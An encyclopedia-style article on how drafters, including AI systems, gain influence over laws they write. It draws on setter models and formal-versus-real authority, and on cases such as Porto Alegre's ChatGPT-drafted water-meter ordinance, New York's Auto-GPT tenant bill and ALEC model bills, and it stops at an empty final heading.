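# Agenda-setting power of AI systems that draft laws, regulations and official documents

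## How writing a draft gives influence over a decision

Agenda-setting power is the influence a person or group gains over an outcome by choosing which subjects and options come up for decision. Political scientists and economists have studied it mostly in legislatures, committees and local referendums, where whoever writes the proposal can often get more than their own votes would win them. The question now arises for AI too, because officials have begun asking AI systems to write laws, regulations and official records while keeping the final decision for themselves. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists a Brazilian municipal government (Porto Alegre's) that used AI to draft legislation in 2023, the United Arab Emirates' plan to do the same nationally, and a similar plan reportedly under way at the US Department of Transportation.

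Drafting a rule gives the drafter influence over what it says, even when no AI is involved. Suppose a mayor wants food trucks off one crowded street and asks the city's lawyer for a rule. The lawyer returns six pages that bar the trucks from the street but also set a permit fee, a fine, a minimum distance from schools, an appeals procedure, and a definition of "food truck" that happens to cover coffee carts. The mayor reads the first page closely, skims the rest and signs. Nobody tricked the mayor, who could have struck out any line, but the lawyer decided that coffee carts need permits.

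The lawyer here is the drafter, meaning the person, group or AI system that writes the text that others decide on. The mayor is the decider, the person or body with formal authority to adopt, change or reject it. De facto delegation occurs when a decider formally makes the decision but someone else makes the choices in it, as happened with the coffee carts. An AI drafter is usually a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text that writes in response to instructions called prompts. A prompt can be a single line asking for a food truck ordinance or many pages of requirements.

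### The setter model

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) contains the standard formal account. Economists had mostly assumed that majority voting delivers what the median voter wants, meaning the voter whose preferred amount is in the middle. That result depends on competition, because if one side proposes too much, a rival can propose less and win. Romer and Rosenthal asked what happens when only one body can make proposals. This "setter", something like a school board or a public works bureau, wants as large a budget as it can get. It proposes one figure, and the voters say yes or no. If they say no, a fallback set in advance by law takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. This fallback is the status quo, which for a draft law is the rule that stays in force if the draft fails.

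The setter therefore asks for the largest sum that a majority still prefers to the status quo, and can get more when the status quo is worse. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the state of the old bridge affects whether a replacement is worth building, but not how big it should be. When the department makes the proposal, however, voters will approve a bigger bridge if the old one is in worse condition. If the old one is bad enough, they will approve a bridge that is bigger than any of them wants.

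Romer and Rosenthal saw an odd implication for budget reform. Congress was then considering bills under which federal programmes would have to be justified from zero every five years. They thought this might strengthen the agencies wherever most members wanted a programme to continue, because members would then have to choose between the agency's figure and no programme.

Suppose a lawyer drafts a rule that changes only the fine for an unlicensed food truck, and the mayor can only sign or refuse it. The fine is now $200. The mayor would like $500 and the lawyer would like $900. Assume that the mayor cares only about how far the fine is from $500, in either direction, and signs when the draft and the present fine are equally good, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model. Refusing leaves the fine at $200, which is $300 from the mayor's ideal. A fine of $800 is also $300 away, so the lawyer writes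 $800 and the mayor signs. The mayor is no better off than before, and the lawyer gets the whole gain from changing the rule.

Most deciders can rewrite a draft as well as sign or refuse it. The time, skill and political effort they need to check and change it can be called the revision burden. Suppose the mayor's ideal fine is 5, and the mayor dislikes this burden as much as a fine 1 away from that ideal. The mayor will no longer accept a fine of 8, because rewriting the draft to say 5 is now the better option. The highest fine the mayor will accept is 6.

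In general, let d be the drafter's ideal, m the decider's ideal, q the status quo and c the revision cost, with d above m and m above q. The outcome is

min(d, m + min(m − q, c)).

The inner minimum is the smaller of what the decider loses by refusing the draft (m − q) and by rewriting it (c). The outer minimum caps the result at d because a drafter has no reason to go further.

| Status quo (q) | Revision cost (c) | Outcome when m = 5 and d = 9 |
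|---|---|---|
| 2 | no rewriting possible | 8 |
| 4 | no rewriting possible | 6 |
| 0 | no rewriting possible | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 |

If the burden of revising a draft exceeds m − q, the distance between the decider's preferred policy and the status quo, the decider would rather reject the draft than rewrite it, so increasing the burden further changes nothing. Below that level, the burden of revising alone determines the outcome, and the status quo has no effect.

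It is less clear how far this applies to legislatures, which vote in several rounds and amend proposals along the way. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* describes a body of theory in which the setter has near-dictatorial influence if everyone votes sincerely, and considerably less if they vote strategically. The article argues that the second result assumes one special type of agenda, and that under the agendas legislatures actually use, the setter has more influence even when voters are strategic. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) proved that a broad family of procedures leads to equivalent outcomes if the voting rule is the same. Changing the order of amendments may therefore do little to reduce a setter's influence.

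### Evidence from school budgets

Oregon offered a good test. School boards there had to win a referendum for any budget above a legal limit, which was based on the district's 1916 spending plus 6 per cent a year. As a result, some districts had a comfortable budget to fall back on if voters said no, while others had almost nothing, for reasons that had little to do with their current needs.

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 Oregon school districts that voted on budgets in 1971. They estimated that a district needed a fallback budget of about $211 per pupil to keep its schools open. Districts with a fallback just below that threshold proposed budgets 14.3 per cent higher than districts just above it. The threat of closure was real, since failed votes closed schools in a few districts for several months.

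Part of each district's fallback was state aid, which averaged about $229 per pupil, but the estimates suggest that voters acted as if the aid did not exist. If they had counted it, nearly every district would have been above the threshold. Boards could ask for more because voters thought refusal would be worse than it was.

The boards could not predict votes as accurately as the theory assumes. A setter who could predict the vote exactly would never lose, but 42 of the 111 districts lost their first vote. Sixteen of these proposed the same figure again, and three proposed a slightly higher one. Nearly all got a budget through by the third attempt, which suggests that some of the success that the theory explains by skill in predicting votes was due to persistence.

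Oregon later changed the fallback itself, which gives stronger evidence than comparing districts at one moment, where other explanations are possible. From 1987 through 1990, a "safety net" gave districts at least the previous year's spending if voters rejected the new budget. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this sharply limited the setters' ability to use the fallback as a threat. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, which covers Oregon votes between 1981 and 1986, had concluded that districts used low fallbacks to get voters to approve more spending than they wanted. The effect varies with the setter. Among 544 New York districts in the 1975–76 school year, Romer, Rosenthal and Munley found that large districts behaved more like budget-maximizers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter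 wanted.

### Many choices in one text

Voters saw the school budget as a single number, but a law contains many choices. Modeling proposals as points on a line therefore leaves out the possibility that a mayor who receives a six-page ordinance may not know everything it contains, or even notice that there was a choice to make.

Suppose the food truck draft contains 20 substantive choices, and the mayor's instruction fixed 3 of them. The mayor checks 7 of the others closely enough to change any that are wrong. The lawyer settles the remaining 10, half of the total. In general, if a draft contains n choices, and the person who requested it fixes f by instruction and checks k of the others, the drafter settles n − f − k.

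That is a favourable case for the reader, since it assumes that every check falls on a choice the instructions didn't cover. A reader who asked for three things will naturally look for those three first. If 3 of the 7 checks are used to confirm them, the reader checks only 4 other choices and the drafter settles 13. A longer draft also leaves more to the drafter. With 40 choices, the same 3 instructions and 7 checks on other points, the drafter settles 30.

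The drafter has to make some of these choices, since a fine must have an amount. Others are unrequested provisions, which are substantive choices the instruction did not ask for, like the permit for coffee carts. The count doesn't measure how much each choice matters, and it exaggerates the loss of control wherever the drafter chooses as the decider would have. If the lawyer guesses the mayor's wishes correctly nine times in ten, only one of the ten unchecked choices should go against those wishes, though the mayor has no way of knowing which one.

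### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. This distinction helps explain how a decider with every right to change a text can let half of it through without being lazy or deceived. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a board of directors but rarely much real authority.

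In their model, a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) look for a project to carry out. The agent learns what the projects are worth with probability e, and the principal learns it with probability E. Both probabilities depend on effort. An informed principal picks the project she likes best. An uninformed principal accepts the agent's proposal, because choosing without information could leave her with a much worse project. The agent has real authority when he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. If the principal is informed 30 per cent of the time and the agent 90 per cent, the agent's proposal decides the matter 63 per cent of the time, even though the principal could overrule any proposal.

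How much the principal checks depends on what she stands to gain. Her own best project is worth B to her. The agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests match. Her expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of her effort. She raises E until the cost of a little more checking equals the gain from it, which is (1 − αe)B. That gain shrinks as the agent gets better at the job. Take α = 0.8. With an agent who is informed half the time, the gain is 0.6B. With an agent who is informed 95 per cent of the time, it is 0.24B. A sensible principal therefore checks a competent agent less, and real authority passes to the agent as a result.

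Aghion and Tirole conclude that an overloaded principal, who has little time for each matter under her authority, ends up endorsing many projects that are not the best for her. Urgency has the same effect. They give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they wait for the finished document before getting involved.

In their model, a boss can gain by giving up some control, because an agent who expects to be overruled puts in less effort. This does not obviously carry over to AI. There is no reason to expect a language model to write a worse draft for an official who often changes drafts, so the case for leaving its text alone has to rest on the time saved and the quality of the text.

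### Issues that never reach the page

Even a reviewer who reads every line of a draft can check only what the drafter wrote down. *Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) objects to measuring power by who wins open decisions, because people also exercise power by keeping issues from coming up. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) calls this nondecision-making and defines it as limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, institutions and procedures. A draft can have a similar effect on a small scale. Suppose a lawyer drafting a parking rule for a mayor doesn't mention that trucks could park on a crowded street after six in the evening without bothering anyone. The mayor may then approve the rule without ever considering that option.

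Framing, the way a text defines the problem, the parties and the terms, also shapes what readers think is at issue. Titling the food truck rule "Obstruction of pavements" encourages an argument about pedestrians, while titling the same clauses "Licensing of small vendors" encourages one about livelihoods. The theorist Steven Lukes went further than Bachrach and Baratz and counted shaping what people want as a third dimension of power, according to David Hubert's textbook chapter *The Nature of Political Power*.

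Bachrach and Baratz thought this could happen without a plot. Those who dominate a town might not be conscious of it, because nobody had ever seriously challenged them. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, complained that the idea of a nondecision did not distinguish covert control by particular people from bias in the system as a whole. The complaint seems fair, and the distinction is useful for AI. A company that trained its model to leave software makers' liability out of draft laws would be exercising covert control. But a model might also leave liability out without anyone intending it, because few of the laws in its training text mention it.

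Their 1963 definition of power is stricter than ordinary usage. It requires that the two sides' aims conflict and that the weaker side complies because it fears some sanction. An Oregon school board that could close the schools comes close to meeting it. The mayor's lawyer threatens nobody, and so has influence but not power in their terms. The economists' sense of agenda control is broader and covers both the board and the lawyer.

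Bachrach and Baratz also took a warning about anticipated reactions from the political scientist C. J. Friedrich. If a president sends Congress only bills that most members will find acceptable, their passage does not show that he has power over Congress. Similarly, when any draft is adopted unchanged, the decider may have left the choice to the drafter, or the drafter may have known what the decider wanted and written that. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what the decider would have adopted without the draft, which is seldom easy to observe.

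### Drafts that change the reader's mind

A draft may also change what the decider wants, which is fixed both on the line and in Aghion and Tirole's model. People tend to stay close to a starting value when they make a judgement, an effect called anchoring. A mayor who would have chosen a fine of $500 unprompted might read $800 in the draft and come to think $600 is about right. The draft has then moved m from 5 to 6, so with a revision cost of 1 the most the lawyer can get rises from 6 to 7.

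Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can increase the number of choices the drafter settles. If fluent machine prose leads the mayor to check 3 choices instead of 7, the drafter settles 14 of the 20. Experiments have found that suggested text can shift what people write, but measuring the size of both effects in real drafting requires evidence from that setting.

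### Cheap drafts and costly checks

Language models could increase or decrease the drafter's influence. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) identifies drafting as perhaps the policymaking task that the models currently do best. A text that took a lawyer a week may now take minutes, but checking does not speed up to match, because someone still has to work out whether clause 4 covers coffee carts and whether it should. An official with ten hours a week for reading can spend two hours on each of five drafts, but only half an hour on each of twenty, which is the overload that Aghion and Tirole describe. Good drafts reduce checking further, because officials gain less from it.

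The decider can also use a language model. Revising a draft takes effort both to find what is wrong and to fix it, and a language model makes the fixing very easy. A mayor who knows that the fine should be 5 can quickly have the whole text redone. If that reduces the effort of revision from 1 to 0.2, the highest fine the drafter can get falls from 6 to 5.2. The effort falls much less for a mayor who has not spotted the problem.

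A rival draft makes choices easier to spot. If one version covers coffee carts and another does not, the mayor learns that someone has to decide whether to cover them. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition among setters would bring the outcome back to what the median voter wants or leave the setter with some monopoly power. Rival setters were hard to find in a school district, but a second AI draft costs almost nothing. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) reports on debates among AI agents that produced a varied set of legal proposals and a list of articles on which humans would have to arbitrate. Such output gives legislators more options than a single polished text would. The CRAFT principles also suggest using the models to check people's own interpretations for bias.

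Comparing rival drafts reveals nothing where they agree, and two drafts from one model, or from models with similar training, may leave out the same option. Using one model to check another has much the same problem. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) proposes the term "cascading bounded rationality" for the way failures compound when the official, the AI adviser and whoever evaluates the advice all have limited understanding. Whoever chooses the task also sets the agenda, and *Can AI agents make law?* leaves open who or what should decide the subject of the debates and the aspects they cover.

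An AI drafter could have all these effects without having any aim. The lawyer in the example had an ideal fine of 9 and pushed towards it. A language model in the lawyer's place might write a fine of 6 simply because ordinances in its training text tend to have fines of about that size. The mayor faces the same alternatives as before. With a revision cost of 1, any figure from 4 to 6 will stand, because changing it isn't worth the trouble. If the mayor can only sign or refuse, any figure from 2 to 8 will stand. Within that range, the fine is whatever the model happens to write. One lawyer's quirks affect one city, and lawyers in other cities will have different ones, but if officials in a hundred cities send similar prompts to the same model, its tendency can shift a hundred fines in the same direction.

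## The Porto Alegre ordinance and New York's tenant bill

In 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre adopted an ordinance that ChatGPT had drafted in reply to a one-sentence request. Outsiders can rarely see what an official asked a drafter to write or what the drafter returned, but the city council later published both the request and ChatGPT's reply. The filed bill and the enacted law are also public, so a reader can trace most of the ordinance's choices to whoever made them.

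Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who made the request, had heard complaints from residents for months. When thieves stole a household's water meter, the city charged the household for a new one, according to The Brasilians' *Porto Alegre Passes Law 100% Written by ChatGPT*. Rosário said he had asked the municipal water department for help but got no reply, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. In June he tried OpenAI's ChatGPT.

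### From prompt to law

The city council (Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre) gives the prompt in the original Portuguese. Rosário asked for a municipal bill, originating in the legislature rather than the executive, to prohibit the water department from charging property owners for a new meter after a theft. Only the mayor may propose certain kinds of bill in Porto Alegre, such as those creating government jobs, so he was asking for something a councillor could file. The prompt has 49 words, as *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* (Jeantet and Savarese, 2023) reports, and just under 290 characters. Scottish Legal News' *Brazil* gives a length of around 250 characters, which is closer to that of the English translation.

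ChatGPT, then running the model GPT-3.5, took about 15 seconds to return a title, eight articles and a justification, the statement of reasons that accompanies a bill. On 7 June Rosário's office copied all of it unchanged into the council's electronic filing system. The justification broke off in the middle of a sentence about negligent owners because the model had reached its length limit. Rosário did not notice this until the council's drafting section, which checks the form of bills, told his office that the text was incomplete. On 21 June the office sent a second justification, also written by ChatGPT, which is identical to the first up to the break and then continues to a proper ending.

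Two days later the drafting section reported that it had revised the draft, corrected its spelling and made it follow good legislative technique. The filed bill, Rosário's *Projeto de Lei Complementar* (2023), is dated 7 June but contains this later wording.

The council's chief lawyer reviewed the bill in July, and its Constitution and Justice Committee cleared it in August. All 36 councillors approved it in October. Mayor Sebastião Melo signed it on 23 November 2023 as *Lei Complementar nº 993*, and it took effect the same day. On 29 November Rosário announced on social media that ChatGPT had written it.

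| Rosário's prompt | ChatGPT's first draft | Bill as filed | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge to the property owner for a new meter after a theft | Art. 1: the same | No charge to the user of the service | As filed |
| Implied | Art. 2: the department replaces the meter and pays for it | The department pays all costs of installing and maintaining the new meter | As filed |
| Not requested | Art. 3: the owner must report the theft immediately, with all necessary information | The user must do so | As filed |
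| Not requested | Art. 4: the department has 30 days from the report to replace the meter | The same | As filed |
| Not requested | Art. 5: if the department misses the deadline, the owner owes no water bills for the time without a meter | If the department misses the deadline, it may not charge for periods without metering | As filed |
| Not requested | Art. 6: the department may charge for the new meter if the owner's proven negligence allowed the theft | The department will charge only if the user's negligence is proven | As filed |
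| Not requested | Art. 7: the department may issue further rules to apply the law | No such clause | No such clause |
| Not stated, but a law needs a start date | Art. 8: in force on publication | The same | As filed |

### What the human drafters changed

ChatGPT wrote the entire text that Rosário submitted on 7 June, a free-standing law, but the drafting section rewrote it before the council voted. The section turned it into a new Article 20-A of the city's 1987 water code, merged six of the eight articles into one, and reworded nearly every sentence. The council's *Redação Final* (2023), prepared after the vote, has the same provisions and wording as the bill filed after these changes, and so does the law. News reports described the ordinance as written entirely by AI, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Rosário put it to a vote exactly as ChatGPT had written it, but both descriptions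 are true only of the text he submitted.

Human drafters can also introduce unrequested provisions. The prompt and ChatGPT's draft both protected the property owner, but the drafting section changed this to "user of the service". A tenant who holds the water account therefore gets the protection, and also has to report a theft and may have to pay for negligence. The drafting section may have been matching the vocabulary of the water code. But Rosário had not asked for the change, and the section described its edits as matters of spelling and technique.

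The move into the water code also meant that the bill needed the votes of more than half of all councillors, here 19 of the 36, because the code is a complementary law. This made no difference to the bill, which passed unanimously, but it could decide whether a more contested one passes.

The people who handled the justification seem not to have read it closely. ChatGPT's second version has a stray "a" in the phrase "Com a esta lei" ("With this law"). The filed bill has "Com a este Projeto de Lei", so somebody changed "law" to "bill" and left the error beside it. According to the council's account, the drafting section did not alter the justification, but the filed version has several small edits like this one, so it is unclear who made them.

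People rewrote most of ChatGPT's wording but kept most of its choices. The draft had five provisions that were neither requested nor implied in the prompt: the duty to report, the 30-day deadline, the exemption from water bills, the exception for negligence and the department's power to issue further rules. All but the last became law.

### The deadline, the exemption and the exception

Rosário said that he had not thought of the deadline or the exemption before he read the draft. According to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT*, he told Matinal Jornalismo that the exemption was a good idea and that he kept it "even though it wasn't mine". The exemption applies only if the department misses the deadline, though some reports made it sound automatic. Read literally, it then covers the whole period without a meter, so a household that waits 31 days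 would owe nothing for that time, while one that waits 29 days would owe its normal bill.

Rosário's remark suggests that without the draft, his bill would probably have had no exemption. Evidence of what a legislator would otherwise have proposed is usually hard to find. He wanted to show what AI could do, so he had a reason to overstate its contribution, and one of his six staff might have suggested a deadline anyway. But if he is right, ChatGPT had agenda-setting power over this clause without any de facto delegation, since it suggested the option and he considered it before choosing it.

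The exception for negligence drew much less attention. Rosário wanted to stop the department from charging for stolen meters, but Article 6 of ChatGPT's draft let it charge owners who had failed to take "adequate security measures". The drafting section tightened this so that negligence became the only ground for charging, but nobody defined adequate measures. Thieves take these meters from front yards, so the law's protection depends heavily on whether a household is supposed to have a locked box, a fence or neither. The drafting section had also deleted the one article that expressly invited the department to work out such details. Rosário may have wanted the exception, since ChatGPT's justification includes a defense of it, but the published record doesn't show that he weighed it as he did the exemption.

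The formal reviews were not designed to catch any of this. In the council's *Parecer Prévio nº 713/23* (2023), its chief lawyer, Renan Teixeira Sobreiro, considered whether the city could legislate on the subject and whether a councillor could propose the bill. He noted that the user is normally responsible for a meter, but thought that a law could shift that responsibility to the city. He left the merits to the councillors, as his role required, and did not discuss the deadline, the exemption or the exception. The Constitution and Justice Committee's opinion, *Parecer CCJ* (2023), also covers only legal competence and procedure. The committee adopted it by seven votes to none, including that of Rosário, its vice-president.

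A reviewer of the merits might also have asked how the exemption fitted with the rest of the water code. An older amendment, published by the city government (Prefeitura Municipal de Porto Alegre), charged premises without a meter a reduced "social tariff" until they got one. It is unclear whether that rule still applied in 2023. If it did, the code already set what a household without a meter should pay, and the new clause set a different rule. Noticing such a problem requires knowledge of the surrounding law. *Fluência sem compreensão* (2026), a study published by Brazil's Senate, argues that ungoverned use of generative AI moves the bottleneck in lawmaking from drafting to checking. Porto Alegre fits that description, although the council's checks on merits may have been just as thin for bills that people wrote.

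The councillors may well have read the clauses and liked them. The whole article fits on half a page and takes about a minute to read.

### Rosário's defence and the council's objections

Rosário argued that he had done nothing unusual. He told the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo that councillors commonly copy the wording of similar laws from other cities, and that ChatGPT does much the same with laws already on the internet. He has a point, since legislators elsewhere also introduce bills that interest groups have written for them, and a city council that copies a neighbour's ordinance may adopt a deadline without thinking about it.

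But a councillor who copies a 30-day deadline from another city's law can ask that city how often its water department misses the deadline and what the exemptions cost. Rosário couldn't do this because he didn't know where ChatGPT had found the figure. "Who knows where she got the 30-day thing from!" he told The Wall Street Journal, using his usual pronoun for ChatGPT. It might have come from a sensible law, from many laws or from no law about water meters.

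The council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, learned of ChatGPT's role from Rosário's post. He told the news outlet G1 that nothing prohibited it but called it a "dangerous precedent" because more complex laws with other kinds of impact might follow. Within days he told the Associated Press that he had changed his mind after reading more and seeing that AI drafting was going to be a trend. That is a reason to prepare for it, but it does not answer his original worry, because a common practice can still be risky.

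Councillor João Bosco Vaz wanted the law revoked and said Rosário should have talked to his colleagues first. Rosário had deliberately kept the draft's origin secret. He said that if he had revealed it, the proposal "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote", and that it would be unfair to residents to risk losing a good measure over its authorship. He may have been right about the risk, but he was deciding for 35 colleagues that the draft's origin should not count. If they had known, some might have read the clauses more carefully, even if they had no objection to AI. *Lei Complementar nº 1002, de 27 de dezembro de 2023* (2023) amended the same water code a month after the revelation, but does not list 20-A among the amended articles.

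### Why the case is weak evidence about contested laws

Rosário expected the measure to pass easily, and The Wall Street Journal called it "purposefully boring". Almost nobody defends charging people for stolen meters. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, a decider who strongly dislikes the status quo will accept a wide range of proposals, and here every councillor seems to have disliked it. A bill with a 20-day or a 60-day deadline would probably have passed too. The unanimous vote shows that the councillors preferred the bill to the old rule, but not that they would have chosen a 30-day deadline or an exception for negligence if asked.

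On a contested measure, such as a cap on rents, opponents have the motive and often the staff to check a draft clause by clause, so unrequested provisions would be less likely to pass unnoticed. But contested laws tend to be much longer than half a page, and supporters who have barely assembled a majority may accept a clause they dislike because reopening the text could lose them votes. Keeping that majority together is part of the effort of revising a draft. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, and the unanimous vote on Porto Alegre's water-meter ordinance offers little evidence either way.

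Known cases also tend to be the ones politicians wanted to publicize. In KJZZ's *An Arizona law regulating AI was crafted with the use of AI* (2024), Bill Kramer of MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation, called most bills drafted with AI up to then a "gimmick", meant mainly to gain visibility and friendly press. He also thought AI was probably already in common use for writing legislation. Officials who use it routinely have little reason to announce it.

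### A bill whose subject came from an AI agent

Rosário took his subject from residents' complaints and used ChatGPT to fill in the details. In New York, AI also helped choose the subject. Clyde Vanel, a state Assembly member from Queens, used Auto-GPT, an AI agent that is built on the same technology as ChatGPT but can carry out a task in many steps. According to Gizmodo's *NY Lawmaker Uses AI to Write Housing Bill*, his legislative director, Tyler Fritzhand, said the office told Auto-GPT to research New York law, find a gap, and write a bill to fill it and a memorandum justifying the bill. The run took a few hours and cost a few dollars.

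Auto-GPT produced several bills. The office found one, on loopholes in the state's gun laws, too wonky and chose another that would require landlords to give tenants a copy of their lease on written request. The office made the final selection, but from a short list that the agent had drawn up. It had also shaped that list, because it had to refine its broad query before it got a usable result, according to City & State's *New York Assembly member claims to have introduced the first bill* (2023).

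Vanel introduced the proposal as Assembly Bill 6896, which went to the housing committee on 8 May 2023, according to Open States' *A 6896* (2023), though a later interview with him gives July. Unlike Rosário, he disclosed the AI's role from the start. A note with the bill described it as "researched and written by artificial intelligence", with people reviewing and refining its accuracy and language.

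The bill gives landlords 30 calendar days to respond, the same period that ChatGPT chose for water meters in Porto Alegre. Neither of the known instructions mentions that period. The match proves little, because 30 days is a very common deadline in human-written laws and Vanel's staff edited the text, but it is what one would expect if language models fill blanks with the figures most common in their training text.

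Housing specialists criticised the bill's subject more than its drafting. Ellen Davidson, a tenant attorney at the Legal Aid Society, called it "a perfectly fine piece of drafting" but thought it addressed something nobody seemed to have asked for, according to Yahoo's *AI Was Used To Address Housing Crisis*. Linda Rosenthal, who chaired the Assembly's housing committee, said tenants were not clamouring for copies of their leases. James Fishman, a lawyer, pointed out that the bill had no enforcement clause and so would mostly help tenants whose landlords were willing to comply. It also limits tenants to two requests a year, a concession to landlords. The legislature had just failed to pass any housing package and rejected a proposal to limit evictions and steep rent increases.

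Vanel's office knew that leases were not a priority for tenants' groups, but thought the AI had caught something that others had missed. The instruction may explain part of the result, because a request for a gap in the law favours subjects the law does not cover. Tenants and landlords were openly fighting over the eviction proposal and everyone knew the options, so there was no gap to discover. Phil Siegel, the founder of an organisation called CAPTRS, made a similar point about the prompt and suggested starting from ten concerns that tenants had reported. In Bachrach and Baratz's terms, the office's request steered the search towards a "safe" issue, though probably nobody intended that.

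Vanel could not say how Auto-GPT had arrived at the idea. In July 2023 he said it had scoured the internet and the research, but in October he said in City & State's *AI can be used to provide better services for New Yorkers* (2023) that it had found a gap that was "not on the internet or anywhere". A legislator who cannot explain why a subject came up will struggle to judge whether it deserves priority over others.

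Some colleagues objected that voters had elected them, not computer programs. Vanel replied that even a bill "from Mars" would have to pass committees in both houses, win two floor votes and get the governor's signature. He added that people who accept bills from outside groups have no good argument against ChatGPT, although he said he does not take such ready-made bills himself. That process held back his own bill, which returned to the housing committee in January 2024 and never came to a vote. He refiled it in March 2025 as *New York Assembly Bill A06511* (2025), and BillTrack50's *NY A06511* (2025) lists its last step as another referral to the housing committee on 7 January 2026.

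Auto-GPT therefore influenced which bill Vanel introduced, but not which bills the Assembly voted on. A committee can decline to act on a bill without rewriting it or even reading it closely, so the drafter gains nothing at that stage from the bill being hard to revise. Porto Alegre's councillors did vote on their colleague's bill, and its details became law when it passed.

### Lieu, Finegold and Kolodin

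In three other cases, lawmakers reported how much the AI had written. US Representative Ted Lieu's nonbinding resolution, *Expressing support for Congress to focus on artificial intelligence* (2023), matches ChatGPT's text almost exactly apart from punctuation. Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold said ChatGPT drafted more than half of his bill to regulate such models, according to Governing, and supplied 70 per cent of what his office needed. He told WBZ NewsRadio that his staff had to prompt it to cover matters such as risk assessments and the attorney general's role. Arizona state representative Alexander Kolodin used ChatGPT only for the definition of a deepfake in a 2024 law on digital impersonation of candidates. Lawyers reviewed the wording, but a spokesperson for Governor Katie Hobbs told KJZZ that Hobbs did not know about ChatGPT's part when she signed the bill.

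## Model bills written by interest groups

A model bill is a bill that an outside group writes for legislators to introduce. Model bills resemble AI drafting more closely than the copied city laws that Rosário cited, because an outsider may have chosen the subject as well as the wording. Political scientists have studied them mostly in US state legislatures, where many members work part-time with few or no staff.

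### How ALEC's bills reach a legislature

The best-known supplier of model bills is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which conservative activists founded in 1973. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) reports that ALEC's members included about 2,000 state lawmakers, most of them Republicans, and several hundred companies. Lawmakers paid $50 a year to belong, and companies paid between $7,000 and $25,000.

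Lawmakers and companies meet in ALEC task forces on subjects such as taxes or criminal justice. After a task force drafts and approves a bill, ALEC's board must approve it too. ALEC then distributes the bill at events, in publications and on its website, and a member introduces it in their state legislature. Tommy Thompson, later governor of Wisconsin, recalled that he took ideas home from ALEC meetings, would "disguise them a little bit" and then call them his own. ALEC also answers legislators' research questions and supplies witnesses for hearings.

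The New York Times found from meeting minutes that the companies sometimes blocked drafts that most of the lawmakers present preferred, although ALEC maintains that legislators have the final say over which model bills it adopts. ALEC's policy director said that outsiders, including companies and attorneys, wrote most of the bills. The companies can therefore shape the text of model bills. They can also stop a draft from becoming a model bill, which is close to what Bachrach and Baratz meant by nondecision-making.

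The Uniform Law Commission, founded in 1892, also writes bills for states to copy, but it works in the open. Its members are lawyers, including judges, legislators and law professors, who represent their states. A committee publishes its drafts and lets outsiders attend its meetings. The full commission then debates the text section by section at two or more annual meetings, and each state casts one vote on the result. Trade associations send observers and argue for changes, so interest groups have influence too. But legislators can read the earlier drafts, and the finished act includes comments that explain each section.

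The commission wants states to change its acts as little as possible, because it aims to make the law on subjects like sales contracts the same everywhere. A legislature may enact such a text word for word after careful thought, so copying is poor evidence of carelessness without knowing how the legislators handled the text.

### The 2019 search for copied bills

In 2019, USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, published a two-year investigation of model bills. Reporters collected more than 2,100 of them from groups' websites, news coverage and interviews. USA Today and the Republic then compared them with nearly a million bills, most of them from between 2010 and October 2018.

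According to the Center for Public Integrity's account of the matching, the program compared a model with a bill only if they shared a keyword, such as "guns", to save computing time. It reduced words to their roots, so that "walked" and "walking" counted as the same word, and looked for shared strings of at least six words. If it found one, it gave the pair a score of up to 100, based on the length of the longest shared string and the number of shared strings of at least five and at least ten words. The journalists counted only bills that scored 80 or more.

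They found at least 10,000 copied bills, of which more than 2,100 became law. A column in The Gazette gives the full count as 10,163, with 42 per cent copied from industry groups, 40 per cent from conservative groups and 16 per cent from liberal ones. About one copied bill in five passed, but that rate means little without the pass rate for similar bills that were not copied.

The total is only about 1 per cent of the bills searched, though the true share is probably higher. Another 10,000 or so bills scored below 80 but were likely copies, many groups keep their model bills private, and the program could not detect a bill that put a borrowed idea in new words. The count may also include some false matches. The National Press Foundation's *How to Report on “Copycat Legislation,” from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* points out that most opioid bills contain the same standard definition of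 opioids, which need not come from a lobby. The high cut-off should have excluded most such matches.

In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin used a different method and found even more bills from a single source. They trained a classifier to detect shared concepts as well as shared wording, and estimated that legislators derived 10,370 bills and 1,573 laws between 1995 and 2013 from nearly 1,000 leaked proposals by one business lobbying group.

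The journalists also interviewed more than 50 sponsors. Half knew they had sponsored model legislation, while 20 did not know where their bill came from or said they had written at least part of it. In Wisconsin, the office of the Assembly speaker, Robin Vos, sent the legislature's nonpartisan lawyers a campus speech bill from the Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank. The office asked for it to be "drafted as stated", so lawyers who might have questioned the text were told not to change it.

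### The Asbestos Transparency Act

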